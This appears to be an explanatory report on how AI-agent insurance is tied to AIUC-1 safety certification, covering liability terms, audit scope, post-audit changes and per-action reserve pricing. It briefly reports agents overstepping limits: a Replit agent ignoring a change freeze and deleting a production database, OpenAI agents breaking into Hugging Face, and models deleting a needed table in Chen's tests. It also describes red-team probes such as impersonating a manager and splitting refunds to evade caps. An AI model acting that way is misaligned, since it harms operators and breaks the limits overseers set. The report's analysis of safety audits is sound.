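# Insurance for AI agents tied to safety certification: can an audit set the price?

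## How certification and insurance for AI agents are combined

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a database, with little or no human approval of each step. A small number of insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover financial losses caused by agents' mistakes. Some of these policies require the agent to first pass a safety audit, which examines the system and its operator against stated requirements. In the best-known arrangement, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) of San Francisco publishes a certification standard, AIUC-1, and arranges policies tied to it. According to AIUC, the audit result affects both whether a company can buy cover and what it pays. If so, the price of a policy should provide some information about how safe the agent is, though it is hard to determine how much.

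### How liability insurance works

Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to people it has harmed. One such liability arose when a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay compensation after its customer-service chatbot invented a discount (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Many policies also cover first-party losses, meaning damage to the policyholder's own business. For example, a coding agent made by the software company Replit ignored an instruction to freeze all changes and deleted a production database.

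Suppose a bank insures a voice agent that answers customers' questions about loans. The premium is the price the bank pays for the policy, say $40,000 a year. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $1 million and the agent misquotes interest rates to so many customers that the bank owes them $1.5 million, the bank must pay the remaining $500,000 itself. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover. For example, the policy might exclude failures of the agent's language model, which the bank rents from an outside developer. If a faulty update to that model caused the misquotes, the insurer would pay nothing.

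The carrier is the insurance company that pays claims from its capital. A managing general agent is a firm that selects and prices risks on behalf of carriers, and it may bear little or none of the loss itself. The bank might deal only with a managing general agent, which reviews the voice agent and quotes a price, while the carrier pays for the misquoted loans.

Insurance can also go wrong through adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection is the tendency of worse risks to buy insurance when the insurer cannot tell them from better ones. For example, a second bank might have a similar voice agent but no filters on its answers and no staff monitoring it. If the insurer charges both banks the same premium, the careful bank finds the policy too expensive and goes without, while the careless bank buys it. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once insured. Even the careful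 bank may stop checking what its agent tells people about large loans once the insurer pays for the mistakes.

### Why insurers cannot price agents from past claims

Insurers price car policies using past losses from similar drivers and cars, but they have no comparable record for AI agents. Rajiv Dattani, one of AIUC's founders, gave two reasons in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. First, the technology changes so fast that historical AI losses come from systems older than today's language models. Second, an insurer that sells no AI product has no way to collect data on AI losses, so companies write off small losses without the insurer hearing about them.

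Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) state the problem most fully in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study that AIUC led with co-authors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI developers. They note that the length of task an agent can finish on its own doubles roughly every four months, so an agent may change a good deal between the start of a policy and its renewal, as may the company's safeguards. Losses are already occurring. Trout and colleagues count some 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140 percent on the year before, and Rosanes reports a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals knew of clients with losses linked to AI. But to price a policy, an insurer needs to know which kind of agent caused the loss, how much work it was doing and what safeguards it had, and a count of lawsuits doesn't provide that information.

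Insurers already carry much of this risk, whether or not they have priced it. Most business policies neither name AI losses nor exclude them. Insurers call this "silent" cover, as opposed to affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. In their AIUC study, Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover accounted for more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, gives the same proportion and credits it to the broker Aon. Three of the study's co-authors work at Aon, so both figures probably come from one estimate.

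When a policy does not mention AI risk, the insurer has collected no premium for it and the policyholder cannot be sure of payment. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary in Mondaq, called it "far from clear" whether a loss from an agent's autonomous activity is a covered event under existing cyber policies.

Many insurers have responded by writing exclusions. Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026 and is considering others for agents. According to S&P Global, citing the Financial Times, American International Group (AIG), W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to limit what they owe on AI claims. An insurer that gets permission may not use it, and an AIG spokesman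 told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically. Still, the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that the option alone leaves policyholders exposed, because an insurer can apply the exclusion at the next renewal with little notice. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for other insurers.

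PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some industry figures consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies. That suspicion is reasonable about the 90 percent figure, since AIUC and Aon both stand to gain from demand for new cover. It is less convincing about the exclusions, which insurers are preparing for their own reasons and at some risk of annoying their customers.

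An insurer that wants to sell affirmative cover therefore needs a way to tell good agents from bad without relying on past claims. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests there are differences worth finding. Researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models of similar ability and age, and the results varied greatly, apparently because the models had different safeguards. The experiment tested models rather than agents and covered only one kind of loss. It gives an insurer a reason to examine the system itself, but it doesn't show that an audit would find what matters.

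### From standard to policy

AIUC's proposal has four steps.

1. A standard sets out what a safe agent and a responsible operator should have in place. AIUC-1 contains 51 requirements grouped under six principles.
2. An auditor checks the agent and its operator against the standard, using documents, system records and attempts to make the agent fail.
3. If the agent meets the requirements, it receives a certificate, a statement that a named system met the standard at a given time.
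4. A carrier offers affirmative cover for the agent, and the audit result affects whether it does so and on what terms.

Dattani argues that the parts should be joined because each is weak alone. Without a list of requirements, an insurer has no agreed way to separate a good risk from a bad one. Without an auditor, a company can simply declare that it complies. And a company has more reason to comply if compliance brings cheaper insurance. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, said in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) that an agent that passes the audit could get better terms, just as drivers get a better rate for airbags and anti-lock brakes.

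Insurers have tied coverage to safety certification before. They helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical wiring was causing house fires, and came to use its mark on an appliance to decide whether to insure it. Those insurers were paying for the fires, whereas AIUC is a new firm that sells certification and insurance together, which affects its independence.

### AIUC's first policies

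AIUC announced its launch on 23 July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Gallin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round*, quotes the company's description of its product as liability cover "for AI vendors and their customers in case an agent fails". From the start, AIUC presented certification as a requirement for cover. According to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025), the policies are for companies that meet AIUC's safety standards. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* says the policies cover up to $50 million in losses and are backed by "the world's most trusted insurers", which AIUC did not name.

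The first named policyholder, in February 2026, was ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and runs a platform where other businesses build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling. AIUC announced in a press release, *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), that ElevenLabs had earned AIUC-1 certification and that "leading insurers" were on that basis offering a policy for the agents ElevenLabs' customers deploy. AIUC gave the example of an agent providing incorrect information to a customer as an insurable event. It did not name the carrier or disclose the policy's limit, premium or wording.

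Later announcements give more detail about certification than about insurance. On 22 July 2026 Lovable (2026), whose platform lets people build software by chatting with an AI, announced that it was the first coding agent platform to earn AIUC-1, but did not mention insurance. Three weeks later, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported that customers using a certified agent have insurance through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate insurers take on risks. It is unclear whether Lovable's customers already have this insurance or can only apply for it. In November 2026 the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) reported that it had become an accredited AIUC-1 assessor after auditing Cresta, which sells AI for customer service, but it did not mention an insurance policy either. ElevenLabs is therefore the only clear public case of a named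 company with both the certificate and the insurance.

Stan also wrote that the certifying body "underwrites the risk", which could mean that it selects and prices the risk or that it backs the risk with capital. AIUC appears to do only the first, since it says that insurers offer the cover to companies that earn the certificate. If so, AIUC acts as a managing general agent, and the unnamed carriers bear most of the loss if the audit was wrong. How much of the loss AIUC would share is not public.

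*AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026), a blog post of 22 September, reported a new $40 million funding round for AIUC. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid put the round at about 34 million euros and AIUC's total funding at about 47 million euros, which agrees with $40 million on top of the original $15 million.

### AI cover without a public certificate

A company can also buy AI insurance that isn't tied to certification. The smallest step is to add an endorsement, a clause that amends an existing policy. The insurer CFC, for instance, has amended its technology, professional liability and cyber policies to cover AI explicitly. Endorsements can also reduce cover. Ropes & Gray describes some that cap AI payouts below the policy's main limit, and others that require a company to disclose its AI use and governance as a condition of cover.

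Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that mainly insures other insurers), sells something closer to a performance guarantee, which pays when an AI model makes errors or falls short of what its seller promised. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that limits run up to $50 million. Armilla offers an AI liability policy with Chaucer, an insurer at Lloyd's, and relies on its own assessment of the client's system. Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents, available from January 2027. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes no certificate requirement for the Cowbell policy and reports that it will pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output.

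Insurers other than AIUC also test AI before covering it. The Wall Street Journal notes that insurers often base AI policies on simulations that test how likely errors are. The results of a private assessment go to the insurer but usually not to the client's customers. A public certificate shows those customers that the agent passed an assessment, which is useful to a company trying to sell its agent to a cautious bank, but it gives the insurer no more information than a good private assessment would.

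These policies are all small compared with the risks at the top of the market. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, another AI insurer affiliated with Lloyd's, told the Journal that the largest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Trout and colleagues believe insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data, standards and policy wording. For now, the link between audit and price applies to ordinary businesses that build or use agents, and to losses in the thousands or millions.

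### What is public about the price

AIUC made its one firm statement about price at its launch, when it said, as Gallin reports, that the cost and availability of insurance depend directly on audit results and that "safer systems are offered better terms". In the podcast interview, Dattani said that failing to meet particular requirements would affect a company's premium, and that insurers could use test results in their pricing models. Kvist was more cautious in Goldman, saying that certified systems *could* get better terms.

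Almost nothing else is public. Neither AIUC nor any carrier working with it appears to have published a rate, a schedule of discounts or the text of a policy, and ElevenLabs has not disclosed what it pays. Insurers commonly keep such details private, and a young company has commercial reasons to do the same, so their absence is no sign of bad faith. But without them, outsiders cannot verify the connection between the audit and the premium.

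Medical malpractice insurance offers an example of better evidence. Trout and colleagues describe how, after malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, American anesthesiologists and their insurers set up a project that pooled claims data and worked out safer practices. Doctors who adopted those practices had their premiums reduced by 15 to 25 percent. Because the size of the discount is known, one can at least ask whether it is about right, which is not yet possible for AIUC-1.

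### Three claims about certification and price

Enthusiasm for the model tends to run together three claims:

- Certification makes an agent insurable.
- Certification lowers an agent's premium.
- An agent's premium measures its safety.

Each could be true while the next is false, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The claim that certification makes an agent insurable is the best supported, provided it means only that a certificate can make a particular policy available. AIUC says this happened for ElevenLabs. If the claim means that agents cannot get insurance without a certificate, it is false today, because CFC and Munich Re have customers who are insured without one, and other businesses' agents have silent cover. It may become truer as exclusions spread. Trout and colleagues call for auditable standards that "set the minimum requirements for insurability", but they are more tentative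 when advising reinsurers, who they say should encourage carriers to consider certain standards in underwriting, and "possibly as a minimum requirement".

A good test of whether certification lowers the premium would compare two quotes for the same agent, with the same limit and policy wording, one with the certificate and one without. No such pair is public. If only certified agents can buy the policy, the certificate cannot explain why one policyholder pays less than another. Any difference due to the audit would have to come from its detailed results, such as how often the agent failed under test. "Better terms" also need not mean a lower premium, since a safer agent might get a higher limit or fewer exclusions for the same price.

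The claim that the premium measures safety is much stronger. Neely writes that "the premium becomes the audit." He opens by saying that the price of trusting an AI agent "now has a number on it", but his post doesn't give a premium. The numbers in it are the size of AIUC's funding round and those in a hypothetical accident. Even a published premium would be hard to read as a measure of safety, because it depends not only on how often the agent fails but also on how much work it does, what each failure costs and which losses the policy excludes. Suppose a much larger bank installs the same voice agent as the careful bank in the earlier example, with the same safeguards, and the agent takes a hundred times as many calls. The larger bank's premium should be far higher even though its agent is just as safe.

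## Defining the system that is certified and insured

An audit can inform the price of a policy only if the auditor and the insurer have the same system in mind. With AI agents this is harder than it sounds, because "the agent" can mean several things. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers' questions and issue refunds, and the agent handles one million conversations a year. Someone who talks about this refund agent may mean:

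- the foundation model, the general-purpose language model that writes the agent's answers and that the shop or its supplier rents from a developer such as OpenAI;
- the platform, the software that a vendor sells for building agents on top of a model;
- the configured product, which is the platform with a particular model, tools and standing instructions (the system prompt), and which the vendor may sell to hundreds of shops;
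- the deployment, which is the product as this one shop runs it, with access to the shop's orders and payments, its own refund limits and its own staff to take over difficult cases.

The shop loses money through the deployment, so an insurer needs to know about the deployment. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* takes the same view, arguing that an assessment of the foundation model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". AIUC wrote it in July 2026 for the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, which was consulting on how banks and insurers should adopt AI. The response asks assessors to look at the whole "agentic system", meaning the agent together with its prompts, data, tools, permissions and human oversight. It also asks them to record the system's "operating envelope", the tasks, limits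 and approval rules within which the operator has agreed to let it work. The shop's envelope might allow refunds of up to $100, paid to the card the customer used, with anything larger going to a member of staff.

AIUC's own example is a refund agent. Under AIUC-1, the operator would restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the rate or value of its transactions and log every tool call. The operator could also require a person to approve sensitive actions, which the standard treats as a supplement. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Most of these settings are chosen in each deployment, so an auditor who examines only the vendor's platform can confirm that a shop could set a refund limit, but not that a particular shop has set one.

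Suppose a law firm uses the same software only to summarise internal documents. It could hold the same AIUC-1 certificate as the shop. But its agent has no payment tool, and an employee who reads a bad summary may notice the mistake. Auditors assess only the requirements that apply to a system, so the law firm's certificate is presumably based on fewer checks of what the agent can do with its tools. An insurer that knew only that both agents had passed would have no reason to charge the shop more, even though the shop is a much higher risk.

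### What ElevenLabs certified and what it insured

ElevenLabs is a difficult case because its customers build the agents, more than three million by its count. In its version of AIUC's announcement, ElevenLabs says that "ElevenLabs Agents" went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. That is about one test for every 500 agents, so the testers cannot have examined each agent. They must have tested the platform or sample agents built on it. Neither company says which, or what model, prompt and tools the tested configuration had.

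The same page is good evidence that the certificate does not cover customers' agents. ElevenLabs tells customers that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification" and that they can finish the process in weeks. One customer, whose voice agent answers property enquiries, earned its own certificate in four weeks with help from ElevenLabs' engineers. It would not have needed one if the platform's certificate already covered that agent. The remaining quarter or more presumably includes what the customer controls, such as the agent's instructions and tools.

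The insurance seems to cover more than the certificate does, since it is meant for the agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. AIUC doesn't say whether all three million agents are insured this way, whether each customer has to apply, or whether a customer must certify its own agent first.

It is also unclear whom the policy insures. Both announcements call ElevenLabs the first company "to go live" with the policy, which suggests that ElevenLabs is the policyholder. Yet both present the cover as protection for the businesses that use the agents. Trout and colleagues point out that agent developers, the businesses that deploy agents and foundation model providers all need cover, and that a policy for one doesn't necessarily help another. If a property company's voice agent misstates a rent and a tenant sues, the property company needs its own cover. A policy that insures only ElevenLabs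 would pay only if the property company could recover the money from ElevenLabs, which their contract may rule out.

AIUC itself told the FSB that certificates held by a provider "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. AIUC was advising banks, but the same applies to an insurer pricing coverage for a customer's agent, because ElevenLabs' certificate alone does not show that the agent is properly configured and controlled.

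### Who chooses the scope

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser writes that the AIUC-1 standard does not define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which of its agents to certify, and which tools and data the audit covers. A vendor with five agents could submit only the least risky one.

AIUC's more recent statements partly address this. AIUC told the FSB that AIUC-1 applies to "identified agentic systems", so a certificate should identify a system, not just a company. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, also describes the certificate as covering a specific system or product. AIUC has also defined an AI agent, roughly, as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and has some freedom to choose and carry out its own actions. But it proposed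 that wording for the FSB's glossary and did not present it as the text of AIUC-1, so it doesn't refute Zeltser. Even a definition in the standard wouldn't resolve his complaint about scope, because a company could still choose which of its agents to submit.

The firms that carry out the audits could limit that choice. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, says that an assessment begins by settling which systems it will examine. A company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. That order would suit an insurer. However, it is usual practice, not a rule, and Schellman earns its fees from companies that want to pass. A company that needs a certificate quickly to close a sale has a strong incentive to start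 with an agent that will pass easily.

Certifiers in a neighbouring field have explicit powers over scope. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and India's accreditation board, NABCB, checks the bodies that certify against it. NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) requires such a body to keep the authority to expand or reduce a certificate's scope and to suspend or withdraw the certificate. AIUC reviews the assessment before it issues a certificate, so it could presumably refuse one whose scope was too narrow, though it is not public whether it ever has.

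Until it is, insurers can also use Zeltser's advice to buyers, which is to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. He warns that if the scope names only "the agent", the certificate probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

### When the agent changes after the audit

Even a precise scope goes out of date, because the shop can give its refund agent a new model, a rewritten prompt or a higher refund limit in an afternoon. AIUC calls a change "material" if it could reasonably alter the risk, weaken a safeguard or undermine the conclusion of an earlier assessment. Its examples include new model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and transaction limits, as well as growth in scale and a different customer population. According to Fin, a certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical tests at least every three months, so the shop could run a changed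 agent for weeks before anyone tests it. After a change, the insurer's main options are to require a new test, ask only for notice, change the price or suspend cover.

Only retesting shows whether the agent has become worse. It suits a new model version best, because nobody can tell from a developer's description how the new model will respond to a customer who lies about a missing parcel. But if every prompt edit triggered a full audit, the shop would put off fixing known problems. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment, in which the operator works out which risks and safeguards the change affects and tests those. This is sensible where the operator can show that the rest of the system is unaffected, which is easier for a new payment tool than for a prompt edit, because an instruction to sound more sympathetic might also make the agent more generous with refunds.

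Requiring notice costs much less and lets the insurer decide whether a change matters. It works for changes the shop makes deliberately, such as adding a tool or opening in another country, but less well for changes made by the model's developer, which the shop may not know about.

Some changes affect the amount at stake but not the agent's behaviour. If the shop raises the refund limit from $100 to $1,000, the agent may be as reliable as before, but its worst single mistake now costs ten times as much. Testing the agent's reliability would not reveal this larger possible loss, so the insurer should reprice the policy. But a shop that expects a higher premium may be slow to report the change.

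Suspending cover is the harshest choice. It makes sense when the agent has left its operating envelope altogether, such as when the shop lets it send bank transfers that nobody assessed. AIUC advises operators to revisit their approval before expanding an agent's use, and an insurer can reasonably refuse to cover a risk it never assessed. But automatic suspension could leave the shop uninsured without knowing it, perhaps because a developer retired an old model over a weekend. A fairer clause would suspend cover only for losses from the new tool. For a change of model, it could keep the existing cover for a few weeks while the shop arranges a test.

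### How a certificate can cost a policyholder its claim

A shop that ignores these questions may learn the answers only when it makes a claim. Suppose its agent pays out $300,000 in refunds to people who never bought anything. If the policy insures "the certified agent" and the shop has since installed a different model, the insurer can argue that it never insured the agent that caused the loss. If the policy requires a valid certificate and the certificate lapsed in March because of a missed test, the insurer can refuse to cover a loss in April. If the vendor holds the certificate, the lapse may be the vendor's fault rather than the shop's.

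Misdescribing the system causes a different problem. The shop may have told the auditor and the insurer that a person approves every refund above $100, although staff had switched that step off to clear a backlog. The insurer can then say it would not have sold the policy, or not at that price, if it had known.

How far these arguments succeed depends on the policy wording and the law. In England, the Insurance Act 2015 limits them unless the parties agree otherwise. Breach of a warranty (a promise on which cover depends) suspends cover until the policyholder remedies the breach. Even during the suspension, the insurer may have to pay if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have made the loss more likely. If the policyholder misdescribed the risk, but not deliberately or recklessly, and the insurer would only have charged more had it known the truth, it can reduce the payout in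 proportion to the premium shortfall. A shop that paid $40,000 for a policy that should have cost $80,000 would receive half its claim. Many US states are stricter and allow an insurer to cancel the policy from the outset over a material misstatement.

Under the English rule, an insurer that wants to reduce a claim must show what it would have charged for the system as it really was, so a court dispute could reveal how much an audit finding affects the premium. No such dispute over an AIUC-1 certificate appears to have become public.

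### Following the agent through its model provider

Insurers could prevent some of these disputes by monitoring the agent while the policy runs. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers partner with foundation model developers to track how much a policyholder uses AI and to monitor its safeguards. By their count, three developers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, so a few agreements would let insurers monitor most agents.

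A developer's records would show which model version the refund agent used and how often, which is enough to catch an unreported change of model or a rise from one million conversations a year to three million. They would show less about money, because the developer sees the model's refund requests but not whether the shop's payment system pays them.

The shop's own records can fill that gap. AIUC wants operators to log the agent's inputs and outputs, each tool call and its result, the permissions it used and any human approval. It prefers these records to the model's written account of its reasoning, which may not match how the model reached its decision. An insurer would benefit from having both kinds of data, because the shop's logs are more detailed but the shop could alter them after a loss. However, customers' conversations are private, so a shop may reasonably refuse to share more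 than monthly totals.

### Pricing each action

A more radical idea is to decide the price of each consequential action just before the agent takes it. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a program that sits between the agent and the shop's systems. The agent never holds the password to the payment system. It can only propose a refund, and the program then works as follows:

1. It compares the refund with a fixed safe alternative, such as drafting the refund for a person to approve, and makes a cautious estimate of the extra loss the refund could cause. This estimate is the reserve.
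2. It checks whether the reserve fits within a budget set in advance.
3. If so, it deducts the reserve and pays the refund. If not, it takes the safe alternative or passes the case to a person.

Small payments below a fixed cap use none of the budget. For everything else, the budget left at step *t* is the starting budget minus all the reserves so far:

*B*ₜ = *B*₀ − (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₜ₋₁)

Chen derives a guarantee from this. Suppose the chance that a reserve is too small is at most α₁ for the first action, α₂ for the second and so on, and that these limits add up to no more than α. Then the probability that total losses never exceed total reserves is at least 1 − α.

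The guarantee is hard to meet for a busy agent. If the shop accepts a 5 percent chance of failure over 1,000 large refunds and spreads that chance evenly across them, each reserve can have at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of falling short. Few shops have enough data to set a reserve that precisely, and an agent with a million conversations a year could easily issue more than 1,000 large refunds.

Chen tested the idea on a simulated refund desk with five scripted cases, including a routine return and a suspected fraud. With no restrictions, the average loss was $302. A simple cap on each action reduced the loss only to $287 and let through about 75 percent of the agent's actions, weighted by importance. A reserve budget of 700 units let through slightly more, 77 percent, and reduced the loss to $147. With a budget of 1,000 units, every action went ahead and the loss was again $302. Pricing each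 action therefore did better than a flat cap when the budget was 700 units, but the test covered only five cases, all written by Chen.

The tests also exposed a loophole that an auditor would miss by testing refunds only one at a time. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so the program blocked it when the budget was 500. But ten $50 coupons each fell within the cap, needed no reserve and paid out the same $500. To close the loophole, Chen adds up everything the agent pays the same customer within a period and sets the reserve at 1.5 times the amount above $50. The ten coupons then need 1.5 × $450, or 675 units, the same as the single refund. The program also prices the whole bundle before it pays any part of it.

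Beyond the refund desk, Chen replayed 360 recorded attempts by AI models at database tasks and 60 published transcripts of simulated retail and airline agents. In the one live experiment, three models worked on a real database. With a small budget, the program prevented every loss because the harmful actions needed reserves about ten times larger than the budget. When the budget was large enough to allow a harmful deletion, the results varied by model. In all five runs, two OpenAI models deleted a table that was still needed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in only two. Since swapping the model changed the losses under identical rules, an insurer has good reason to treat a new model as a material change.

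This is still far from an insurance product. Chen calls the live experiment "pilot-scale", and it involved no insurer, customers or claims. The guarantee depends on the individual reserves being large enough, and Chen leaves a full test of that for later. The program would not stop someone who stole the payment password. It also prices actions, not statements, so it would have done nothing about the loss Air Canada's chatbot caused just by giving a customer wrong information about how to claim a discount.

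### What the certificate and the policy should both name

AIUC suggests that a record of an assessment should state the configuration, the operating envelope, the date and scope of testing, any unresolved findings and the changes that call for a new assessment. An insurance policy needs a little more, because it must also settle who gets paid. For a certificate and a policy to refer to the same refund agent, both should name:

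- the company that runs the agent and, in the policy, every company it insures;
- the deployment, with its model version, system prompt and data sources;
- the agent's tools and permissions, including refund limits and the actions that need a person's approval;
- the agent's work and expected volume, such as one million customer conversations a year;
- the version of the standard, the date and scope of the tests, and any problems left open;
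- the changes that require a new test or notice to the insurer, and what happens to the cover in the meantime.

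## Auditing the agent

Once the online shop and its auditor have agreed which refund agent they mean, the underwriter, who decides whether the insurer accepts a risk and at what price, most wants to know how often that agent will make a costly mistake. AIUC-1 certification produces plenty of evidence, but much of it concerns whether the shop has safeguards in place. This is easier to check than how often the agent fails, but harder to turn into a price.

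### From scoping to certificate

The standard's requirements fall into six domains. Going by Fin's summary, an auditor would look at matters such as these in the refund agent:

- Data and privacy: whether the agent can reveal one customer's order to another.
- Security: whether an attacker can take control of it with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in text that the agent reads.
- Safety: whether it gives harmful or off-topic answers, and whether staff review risky ones.
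- Reliability: whether it invents facts or misuses its tools.
- Accountability: whether a named person is responsible for it and the shop has a plan for when it fails.
- Society: whether someone could use it to help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to the security consultancy Tevora, recent revisions added requirements on the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, and on how agents prove their identity to other software. Two certificates can therefore reflect different requirements, so an insurer needs to know which edition the auditor used.

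During scoping, the first step of certification, the shop and the auditor agree on which requirements apply. For example, the requirement to test for hallucinations applies to agents that produce text or speech. The shop then gathers evidence, including paperwork such as a privacy policy or a plan for handling failures. Auditors also look at the running system, and Sensiba says they review production code, configuration and logs.

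If the evidence has gaps, AIUC's staff help the company fix them by updating a policy or changing the software, according to Schellman. AIUC runs its technical tests only after this stage. Schellman (2026), in a press release, describes the tests as thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents. When UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, earned its certificate in March 2026, it reported more than 2,000 such tests across a suite of products but did not report how many its products failed.

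The company also fixes weaknesses that the tests expose. The auditor then completes the report and AIUC issues the certificate, usually four to ten weeks after the start.

How AIUC retests a repair matters to an insurer. Suppose a tester claims to be the store manager and gets a refund for a parcel that never existed. The shop then gives the agent an added instruction to ignore customers who claim to be managers. If AIUC repeats the original prompt, the agent will pass, but it might still pay a tester who claims to be the delivery driver. A retest with new prompts would show whether the shop had fixed the weakness or only blocked one example of it. Neither Schellman's nor Fin's account of the process specifies new prompts.

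The results from before the repair are worth keeping too. A shop whose agent failed 200 tests and then passed them all may be as safe today as one whose agent failed two. But the first shop built an agent with 200 problems without noticing, and may do so again the next time it changes the agent.

After certification, the agent is tested quarterly but audited annually, and Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Eleven months after the audit, an insurer may be looking at a certificate based on last year's evidence, while the shop has much newer test results that nobody has asked to see.

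The process may change again soon. Bramwell (2026) reported in October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that AIUC had joined with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, to offer a certification covering the business risks of AI systems and agents. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

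### Following the hallucination requirements

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. If the refund agent tells customers they have 60 days to return shoes when the shop allows 30, the shop may have to honour the promise, as Air Canada did. In AIUC-1, requirement D001 covers safeguards against hallucinations and D002 covers testing for them.

For D001, Prediction Guard, which sells such safeguards, quotes the standard as asking for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". This is a check that compares the agent's draft answer with a trusted source before the customer sees it. In the shoe example, it would work roughly as follows:

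1. The agent drafts an answer that promises a 60-day return period.
2. The program finds the relevant passage in the shop's returns policy.
3. A second model estimates how well the passage supports the answer.
4. If the score is below a level the shop has chosen, the program blocks the answer or passes the customer to a member of staff.

An auditor can confirm from the code that the check exists and that the agent's answers pass through it, but can't tell from the code alone how many false answers get through. Some will, since Prediction Guard itself calls the check probabilistic. The number depends partly on how strict a setting the shop chose. A strict setting also blocks some correct answers and sends more customers to staff, which costs money, so a shop has a reason to loosen it. A strict shop and a lax one could submit the same kind of code as evidence for D001.

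D002 requires the company to appoint outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, and it is mandatory for the agents it applies to. The evidence is a report that sets out the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs. The company must also keep records of the testers' qualifications and independence. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* reproduces the requirement as it stood in April 2026, and AIUC may have revised the wording since.

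Suppose the testers ask the refund agent 1,000 questions about returns, and it invents a rule in 30 of its answers. The shop tightens its grounding check, the testers ask 1,000 new questions, and the agent invents a rule in eight. Their report would satisfy the wording of D002. A report that found 30 failures and listed planned repairs seems to satisfy it too, because D002 sets no maximum number of failures.

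AIUC may well apply a maximum failure rate in practice, since it runs the tests and issues the certificates and must have some way to decide when an agent has failed too often. But no pass mark for D002, or for any other AIUC-1 requirement, appears to be public. There are decent reasons to keep one private. Companies might tune their agents to meet it narrowly, and a failure rate that is acceptable for an agent that summarises documents could be ruinous for one that pays refunds. Without a public pass mark, though, an outsider who learns that an agent passed does not know what it had to achieve.

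### Safeguards and measured performance

Many AIUC-1 requirements resemble D001. The paraphrases published by CompliancePoint, a compliance consultancy, repeatedly begin "implement safeguards", such as safeguards to keep the agent from exposing one customer's data to another. A company meets a safeguard requirement by showing that the safeguard exists and is in use. A performance requirement would set a result the agent must achieve, such as no more than five invented rules in 1,000 test questions. D002 falls between the two because it requires a measurement but not a particular result.

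An underwriter can use a measured failure rate to estimate losses. Suppose 100,000 of the shop's customers ask about returns each year, and each false answer costs the shop $40 on average. At the failure rate in the first test, the agent would give 3,000 false answers a year, costing $120,000. At the rate in the second test, it would give 800, costing $32,000. An underwriter who knew only that the shop has a grounding check could not tell which estimate to use. It is hard to know whether a test rate will carry over to real customers, but the measured rate at least gives the underwriter a figure to adjust.

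Insurers give discounts for safeguards they haven't tested, such as burglar alarms in homes. Trout and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents, basing the price on the system's specifications and safeguards. But home insurers can compare burglary claims from homes with and without alarms, while nobody yet has enough claims to compare shops with and without grounding checks. For now, an underwriter who gives a discount for a grounding check has to guess how large it should be.

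Some safeguards give the underwriter a usable number without any test of the model. If the shop's payment software rejects every refund above $100, no single refund can cost more than that, however badly the agent behaves. The underwriter only needs to know that the limit exists and that the agent can't get around it by splitting a large refund into small ones. Other requirements, such as a plan for shutting the agent down, deal with events too rare to test often, so documents are the sensible evidence for them.

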